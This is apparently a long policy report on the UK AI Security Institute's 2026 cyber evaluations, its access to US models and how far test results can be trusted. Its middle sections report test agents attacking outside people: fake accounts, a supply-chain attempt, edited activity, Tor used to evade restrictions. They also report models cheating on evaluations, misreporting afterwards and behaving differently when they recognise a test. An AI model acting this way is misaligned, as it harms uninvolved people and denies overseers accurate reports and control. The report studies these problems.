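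The institute had said in April that its ranges were becoming too easy because they had no defences. It responded with Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, so a model had to discover a way in that nobody had intended.

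On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into the range in every run they completed. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, although more time or a larger budget might have helped.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
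| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The last column gives the true success rates that would be compatible with each result if the runs were independent. The newer Mythos Preview may well be better at The Last Ones than the first version, but with only ten attempts, a difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The Zero Energy results leave much less doubt.

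GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median GPT-6.2 run used 73 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through.

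The institute was most surprised by how the models worked. They formed theories about how the network's defences behaved, tested those theories with experiments and built their own tools. The institute had seen none of this in its ranges before. The models also solved the range sooner than the institute had expected. Narayan, the AI minister, told Sky News that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

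The institute published important limits to this result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave the same way. The network had automated security software but nobody watching it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial internal access than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they effectively began as an intruder who already had a foothold. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

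The institute still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, more money or a human guide could all improve an attack. This is a fair description of the models' technical skill, but it is less clearly true of the danger to a real company, because a median attack of 15 hours gives a watchful security team a long time to notice. As Thesis9 points out, some news coverage compared the five hours the model took to pass a test with the five months the institute took to build one. Nobody has published how long human attackers would need for Zero Energy, and the institute can't say exactly how much harder it is than The Last Ones.

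### How long until anyone can download it

The adaptation buffer for hacking, meaning the time defenders have to prepare, is getting shorter. In the summer of 2026, the institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The institute trusts the ranges less for this purpose because it has few of them, but they are more like a real attack. Open models may be catching up faster on individual skills than on long operations.

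Open models are also cheap to run. A full-length run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One run with Opus cost $85, which would buy an attacker about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, although that model did not get as far on The Last Ones. The open models' own safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag stays the same, an open model equally good at hacking should appear between March and June 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open models at some point in 2027. Both forecasts could be wrong, because the institute measured the lag against models from before the jump in April and warned that open developers might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested another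 Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

### Who acted, and on whose word

Some of the largest responses in 2026 followed from developers' own announcements rather than the institute's results. The biggest was Project Glasswing. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. The institute had tested the model before deployment and may have influenced the decision, but it published its results only after the announcement, and Anthropic had judged the model dangerous on its own evidence.

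The institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, but the two models' developers made opposite decisions about release. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI made its model generally available. OpenAI put safeguards on the public version, so its choice may have been reasonable, but the institute's measurements did not determine that choice.

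Foreign governments also relied on Anthropic's account. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, warned organisations about Mythos Preview and cited what "Anthropic says" the model can do. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote in a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, that "The timeline is not years, it is months." By then they could draw on both the company's claims and the institute's tests, and it is hard to separate the influence of the two. It is also hard to do so in Washington, where the US centre made new testing agreements with developers in May.

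An independent check was valuable because so much depended on Anthropic's own claims. Sceptics argued that the company, which benefits when people think its product is powerful, was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence. It concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better in practice at *finding* flaws.

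That difference matters to defenders because a model that finds many new flaws gives software makers more to repair, while one that is good at exploiting flaws shortens the time between a flaw's publication and the first attacks, so everyone else has to install repairs faster. The evidence was stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them, and it supports advice to patch quickly even if the sceptics were right about finding them.

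The AI Security Institute's own influence is easiest to see in Britain. Shortly before its Mythos results came out, it worked with the NCSC on *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which explains how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems and detect intruders. The institute linked this advice to its earlier tests of AI agents on realistic attacks, so the advice did not depend on Anthropic's announcement. The institute also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The British government's Cyber Coordination Centre ran a similar exercise with the institute's help.

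The strongest case is Zero Energy. The NCSC had helped design the range, and it published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the institute's results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC asked organisations to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, install urgent repairs "within hours (rather than days)", replace old equipment that they cannot monitor or update, and assume that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is out of date. A developer's announcement would not have produced this response in the same form, because the response was about a test that only the institute had run.

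The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, but said that defenders could probably detect such attacks. It warned against reading the test result as proof that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. An agency that knows how a test works can tone down a frightening headline as well as raise an alarm. This may become more important, because people will eventually stop listening to warnings if they hear about a "step change" every few months.

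Other reactions are harder to attribute to the institute's test. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after the test, according to Thesis9. The test ended on 13 November and OpenAI published the model's system card on the 17th, so much of the work on those safeguards was probably already under way. On 30 November, the day before the institute published its results, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. He may have seen the results in advance, but he had plenty of other reasons for concern, including recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.

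### Is warning the state the most valuable thing an institute does?

The institute said in May that it tracks AI's progress in hacking to help governments prepare. It also works with bodies such as the NCSC that advise businesses. This work can have a broader benefit than repairing one model's safeguards, which attackers can avoid by switching models. A company that removes an exposed system from the internet is safer from every model, including open-weight, stolen and future ones.

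Governments would also struggle to get this information elsewhere. Developers know their own models best, but they have a commercial interest in how dangerous those models appear, and few can compare their models with competitors' under the same conditions. The institute can assess models independently and make those comparisons. Because it often tests models before release, ministers can learn of a new ability before the public does. The public may have to wait until after the launch, as it did for the Zero Energy results, which came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's.

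The counterargument is that a warning changes little if nobody has a duty to respond to it. The NCSC acknowledged that much of its December advice was familiar, and the institute had urged organisations in April to install updates and control access. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* still warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that could exploit longstanding weaknesses. An organisation that has ignored such advice for years may ignore it again, particularly if much of the harm from an attack would fall on customers or the public.

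An invented example shows what is at stake between the two sides. If 10% of the organisations still exposed fixed their weaknesses each month, 34% would have done so after 4 months and 52% after 7. If a legal duty or a more persuasive warning doubled the monthly rate to 20%, 59% would have done so after 4 months, which is more than at the slower rate after 7.

| Share fixing their weaknesses each month | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
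|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 52% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% |

On these assumptions, doubling the speed of response helps more than three extra months of notice. This supports the critics, since testing mainly gives defenders more notice, and binding rules on them might do more to speed up the response. The warning is still useful because legislators need evidence that old security standards are no longer enough before they impose the cost of new ones, and the institute's results are the kind they would use. A measured lag of 4 to 7 months also helps them judge how soon a deadline would have to fall.

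Some parts of government can respond without new laws. Ministers can order their departments to replace old systems, and the institute found real faults in its own platform in two weeks of searching. If the state does not use its own warnings to repair its networks, it is unlikely to persuade private companies to do better.

The case for early warning therefore depends on how much faster organisations fix their weaknesses because of the institute's findings, and nobody has published a figure for this. The NCSC could estimate it by measuring how long organisations take to install urgent updates before and after a warning like the one on 1 December, allowing for the effects of news coverage and companies' own announcements. If the delay falls from weeks to hours, the institute's tests will have protected people from models its testers have never seen, but otherwise Britain will have remained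 exposed despite the early warning.

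## The August 2026 testing incident and how far test results can be trusted

On 4 August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet during one of the hacking tests behind these warnings. It found no resulting harm, but the incident exposed weaknesses in how it ran such tests. Two weeks earlier the institute had published evidence that models often cheat on its cyber tasks, which raises the question of how far the results can be trusted.

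### What the agents did

The test was routine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had also given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed it to download tools. The agents ran on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

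In 10 of the runs, an agent used its internet access against outsiders. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a change to a public software project on GitHub and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Elsewhere in the incident, an agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it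 had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and that vigilance might not stop a more capable agent.

### Discovery, disclosure and repair

The institute noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting such incidents afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models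 Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

The institute took part of the blame. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the task's intended scope. This explains only some of the behaviour, since other agents overstepped even with the correct instructions. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training did not need this instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

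AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, describes an earlier incident that served as a warning. A setup mistake had made a test impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. The institute then sensibly strengthened those systems, but this protected the institute rather than the public. The agents' attacks on outsiders began four days after the post appeared.

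After the July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. In August, it planned to make staff justify internet access each time and to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume now that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The NCSC supported the work.

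Companies had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems from a test environment that was supposed to be offline.

The institute's defenders can fairly say that it handled disclosure well. A week after the alert, it published a count of the runs and described its own mistakes, and it worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted. By comparison, the blogger thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its model was loose. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that the company found only in August. But both companies had disclosed incidents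 before the institute published, so it improved on an existing practice. Nobody is obliged to follow its example, which is one reason some people want incident reporting to be mandatory.

### What realistic tests cost

To learn how dangerous a model could be in an attacker's hands, the institute has to run it without safeguards and with an attacker's tools. A model is also most likely to hurt someone under those conditions. Cutting off internet access makes the test safer, but the results may then understate what an attacker could do. The institute hopes finer network controls will preserve most of the realism.

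It has described the incident as just the sort of behaviour it exists to uncover in controlled evaluations. The discovery was valuable, but the evaluation was not controlled in the most important way, because people who had never agreed to take part became targets.

Better control takes money and time from a public body that already struggles to match companies' pay. Several of the institute's teams worked on the repairs. The pause also left the institute with less information about the models. Earlier in the year, it had estimated that their time horizon for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate at which it would grow by about a third in two months. A testing body therefore needs a security budget that grows with the abilities of the models it tests, even though this spending produces no findings.

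The institute's security also affects its access to models. Developers give it versions they would never sell, and they would have good reason to stop if it could not contain them. The institute and Anthropic investigated this incident together and shared the full transcripts with a small number of researchers on each side.

### Models that cheat

Even a perfectly contained test can give a misleading result. In the institute's July study, nobody prompted the models to cheat. The study defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against the rules. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, a model is allowed to attack the target but not the software that scores the test.

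The researchers used another AI model to review each run's full record of reasoning and actions. They refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results for 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
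| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The differences in cheating rates among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's rate is clearly higher than Mythos Preview's. More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases.

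The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer. Asking them about it afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since they often cheated without mentioning it there. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

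These figures count attempts to cheat. The institute checks transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. NIST reports that when the US centre searched its old transcripts, it found models that had successfully cheated on coding and cyber tests, in some cases by looking up the answers online. According to the UK institute, cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

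Checking by hand is slow, and testers need to report before a launch. A hypothetical model that can solve 40% of a set of tasks honestly, and cheats undetected on a tenth of the rest, would score 46%. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is and too small a computing budget makes it look less capable, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Models that recognise a test

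Tests of how a model will behave, rather than what it can do, have a different problem. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute gave this as a reason for caution in April 2026, when it reported on whether models would sabotage safety research. That month it also described an experiment in which an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and inferred a staff member's identity, despite measures to prevent this.

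*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation with no internet connection. The researchers took a summary of the agent's progress just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

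Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think part of this improvement may have come from the model noticing that it was probably in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its results. Such tests may therefore be least informative about the models that look safest in them.

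Mythos 5 had made the opposite mistake in July by treating real people as part of the test. Its reasons were often poor. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use these tools. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sound advice, because the same excuse would have applied to the attack on a real maintainer.

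Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads a model's thoughts for signs of harmful intent. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in general.

Companies face the same difficulties when they test their own models, so leaving testing to them would not make the results more reliable. The better response is to rely less on any single test, whoever runs it.

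### What a test can prove

When a model completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and cautions that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. The bound also depends on the model solving the task as intended. A model that finds the answer to a hacking task online has not shown that it can break into a network.

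Failure proves much less, because a larger budget or better tools might have changed the result.

Showing that a model is *safe* is harder still, because the tester has to rule out rare events. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all pass without trouble is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester sees no trouble in *n* runs, the highest value of *p* that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

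*p* ≈ 3/*n*

In the July test, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44 runs in total without acting against outsiders. If all five act against outsiders at the same rate, that rate could still be as high as 7%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. A full-length run on a range with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so at that price the runs would cost more than $2.5 million for one model and one kind of test. An agent that misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks would do so 100 times a day if people gave it a million tasks a day.

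Even 30,000 clean runs would be convincing only if the test resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both. A dangerous result is therefore a much stronger basis for decisions than a clean one. A developer or minister can reasonably strengthen safeguards because a model broke into a practice network, but should not weaken them because it failed to. The institute refuses to certify any model as safe, which is consistent with these limits.

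The timing of outside tests also limits what they can catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model. No test of the finished product could have prevented it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is moving into that role itself, so it stands to gain if the idea catches on, but its criticism applies equally to government testers. If they see a model only in the weeks before launch, they can't know what it has already done inside the company.

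## Who controls access: the US agreements and the request to hold models back from Britain

A government institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. The developer's own government can also influence access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. Both companies already had testing agreements with the US government.

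### What the American agreements allow

The American institute made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, quotes their main provision, under which the institute would get access to "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not provide for making the results public, and they did not cover every frontier developer.

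The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the centre had renegotiated both to reflect the administration's priorities. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson called the two partnerships "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda record what each side intends to do and usually create no legally enforceable duties.

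On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government staff can test a model before its release and keep studying it afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes.

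By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. NIST did not break the total down by company or report how many evaluations led a developer to change something. The total is therefore good evidence that the centre had access to models, but little evidence of whether it influenced developers.

A company can still refuse a lot. NIST calls the changes that result from testing "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no duty to fix a flaw or delay a launch, and no penalty for a company that stops cooperating. It also says that developers "frequently" share less protected versions of their models, which implies that they sometimes withhold them.

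Arrangements like these depend on goodwill and on the people who maintain it, and the centre had just lost its director. Axios noted that Chris Fall took over after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, four days into the job.

### A voluntary review with pressure behind it

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second route to early access. Federal agencies would first develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability. A model that scored high enough would become a "covered frontier model", and the government would ask its developer for 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, received it.

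The order gives the US centre only a small part in this. According to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are responsible for the benchmarks. They must consult the director of NIST, the centre's parent body, along with several White House officials.

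The review is formally voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

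Events that month made it harder to tell a request from an order. About two weeks after the export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to a source cited in Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

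Fear of an order like the one against Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI, but it can't be the whole explanation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on this release since before that order (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

Officials and industry sources also disagreed about who was choosing the early users. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations got early access to both companies' models. An unnamed official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may be legally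 free to refuse a request but grant it because it has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market in an evening.

### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Britain had already had a warning in June, when US export controls cut off foreign users. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked Washington for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who expected any relaxation to apply to everyone. Britain regained access on 30 June, when the US government lifted the controls altogether. The dispute was mainly about customers' access, and by late July the UK institute was testing Mythos 5.

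Anthropic launched the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The company said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK institute before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) both describe this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

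The institute had no good substitute for Mythos 5.1. It could test the public version, Fable 5.1, but its cyber tests would mostly measure Fable's classifiers. The institute's riskiest cyber tests were on hold until 1 October because of the July incident, so lacking Mythos 5.1 in September hindered its cyber work less than it otherwise would have. But Anthropic had designed Mythos 5.1 for the life sciences as well as cybersecurity, according to Jones, and the pause did not cover biology.

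OpenAI was still cooperating. In the week that Mythos 5.1 came out, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model, which the company itself rates "critical" for cyber capability. British testers therefore still had access to at least one of the most dangerous American models in early September. Asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners". *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

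On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, rather than from the US centre. A senior administration official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said the United States was entitled to go first "because they're American companies" and had followed the same policy with every new frontier model.

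Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Testing models in Washington first would not address that objection, because it applies to foreign oversight in general.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If so, the institute could soon use those models as an ordinary customer. But it would have lost access to them before public release, and possibly access to the unprotected versions and safeguard prototypes that made its 2025 work with OpenAI so productive.

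On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

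### What officials confirmed

Very little of this is on the record. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, both unnamed. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

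| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 is for US organisations only | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| By 9 September | The UK institute did not get the model before release | Financial Times report; the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | The White House asked two companies to let US agencies test first | Two unnamed sources, one of them a US official; an unnamed British official the next day |
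| 11 October | The administration dropped the request | Telegraph report; no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic |

We can be fairly sure the request was made, because officials on both sides described it. Its connection with Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Butcher and Kommersant both present Anthropic's decision as a result of the White House request, but the decision was public about two weeks before anyone reported the request. The administration may have asked Anthropic privately before the launch, which would fit the official's remark that the policy applied to every new model. Or Anthropic may have acted on its own, having lost its two best products to an export order in June. If Anthropic moved first, the White House was only asking OpenAI to take a precaution that Anthropic had already taken.

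The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. Those are publication dates, so the request and the reversal must both have happened earlier. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was longer, at 40 days from its launch to the news of the reversal. Neither Butcher nor Reuters reported whether the institute then received the model, or whether American agencies would still get access first.

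Access resumed in at least one important case. The institute finished its Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before OpenAI published the model's system card. If the request had still been in force, Britain might have had to issue its December warning to companies later or without the institute's evidence.

### Models that nobody can withhold

Open-weight models are the exception, because an institute needs no agreement to test them. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor its government can withdraw access, and testers can examine the model's internal workings for as long as they like.

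As part of its mandate, the US centre has tested Chinese models without their developers' cooperation. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek, and in July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

The centre's comparisons of Chinese and American models can be criticised as serving industrial rivalry. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and its agreements with American developers are partly meant to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition", in NIST's words. A finding that a Chinese product is weaker than an American one suits both the department and the companies whose goodwill the centre depends on. That conflict of interest does not make a finding wrong. Anyone can download the Chinese model and repeat that half of the comparison,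 although outsiders usually can't test an unreleased American model or one without safeguards. The joint test of Kimi K3 deserves more weight than a purely American one because British testers took part, even though Britain is an ally.

Comparisons of this kind help defenders estimate how long they have to prepare, regardless of the motive behind them or whether the open model comes from China or California.

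Testers usually get an open model only when it is too late to recall it, so testing before release would be most valuable for open models. But TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the American review would cover only models that their developers tightly control. Chinese developers would have had little reason to join the review anyway, but excluding open models also benefits American companies that publish their models' parameters.

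### Would a British law secure access?

Some British proposals would give the institute a legal right to test models. Whether that would have helped in September depends on who was preventing access. For a foreign model, two parties have to agree:

chance of access = chance the company agrees × chance its government allows it

Suppose that each is 90%. The institute then gets 81% of the models it asks for. A British law that every company obeyed would raise the first figure to 100% and the result to 90%, but it would leave the second figure alone. If companies were always willing and only Washington objected, the law would add nothing. (These numbers are invented, and the two chances are not really independent, since a company is more likely to refuse when its government wants it to.)

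The law's reach would also depend on what triggered it. The natural way to regulate a foreign company is to make access a condition of selling in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there were no British sales of the model to which the condition could apply. A developer could respond to a strict rule by delaying its British launch, which would keep the product from the public without helping the institute.

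A British law requiring companies to share their models would be more useful against informal pressure than against a formal US ban. Most accounts describe the White House's September message as a request, although Butcher writes that it "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models. If it was only a request, a company with a legal duty to share its model could have cited that duty in reply. The US government would then have had to give way or formally prohibit sharing with an ally, which is a bigger step than a private call to two companies. But it had already taken such a step in June with its export controls. If the two countries' laws conflict, an American company will almost certainly obey American law.

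The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a few companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced AI development, and that nobody knows on what terms Britain will be able to use the results. A British statute can't change where those companies are, so Britain also needs to give the US government reasons to want the British institute involved.

Two events in 2026 fit the idea that the institute's skill protects its access better than an appeal to the alliance does. In June, Britain asked for an exemption to let its people use the restricted models, and did not get it. In October, it asked for its testers to see models early, and the US administration agreed. Testing is a smaller favour, and Americans benefit from it because British testers report flaws that American companies can fix. The two cases also differ in other ways, including who was prime minister.

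### Who should test first?

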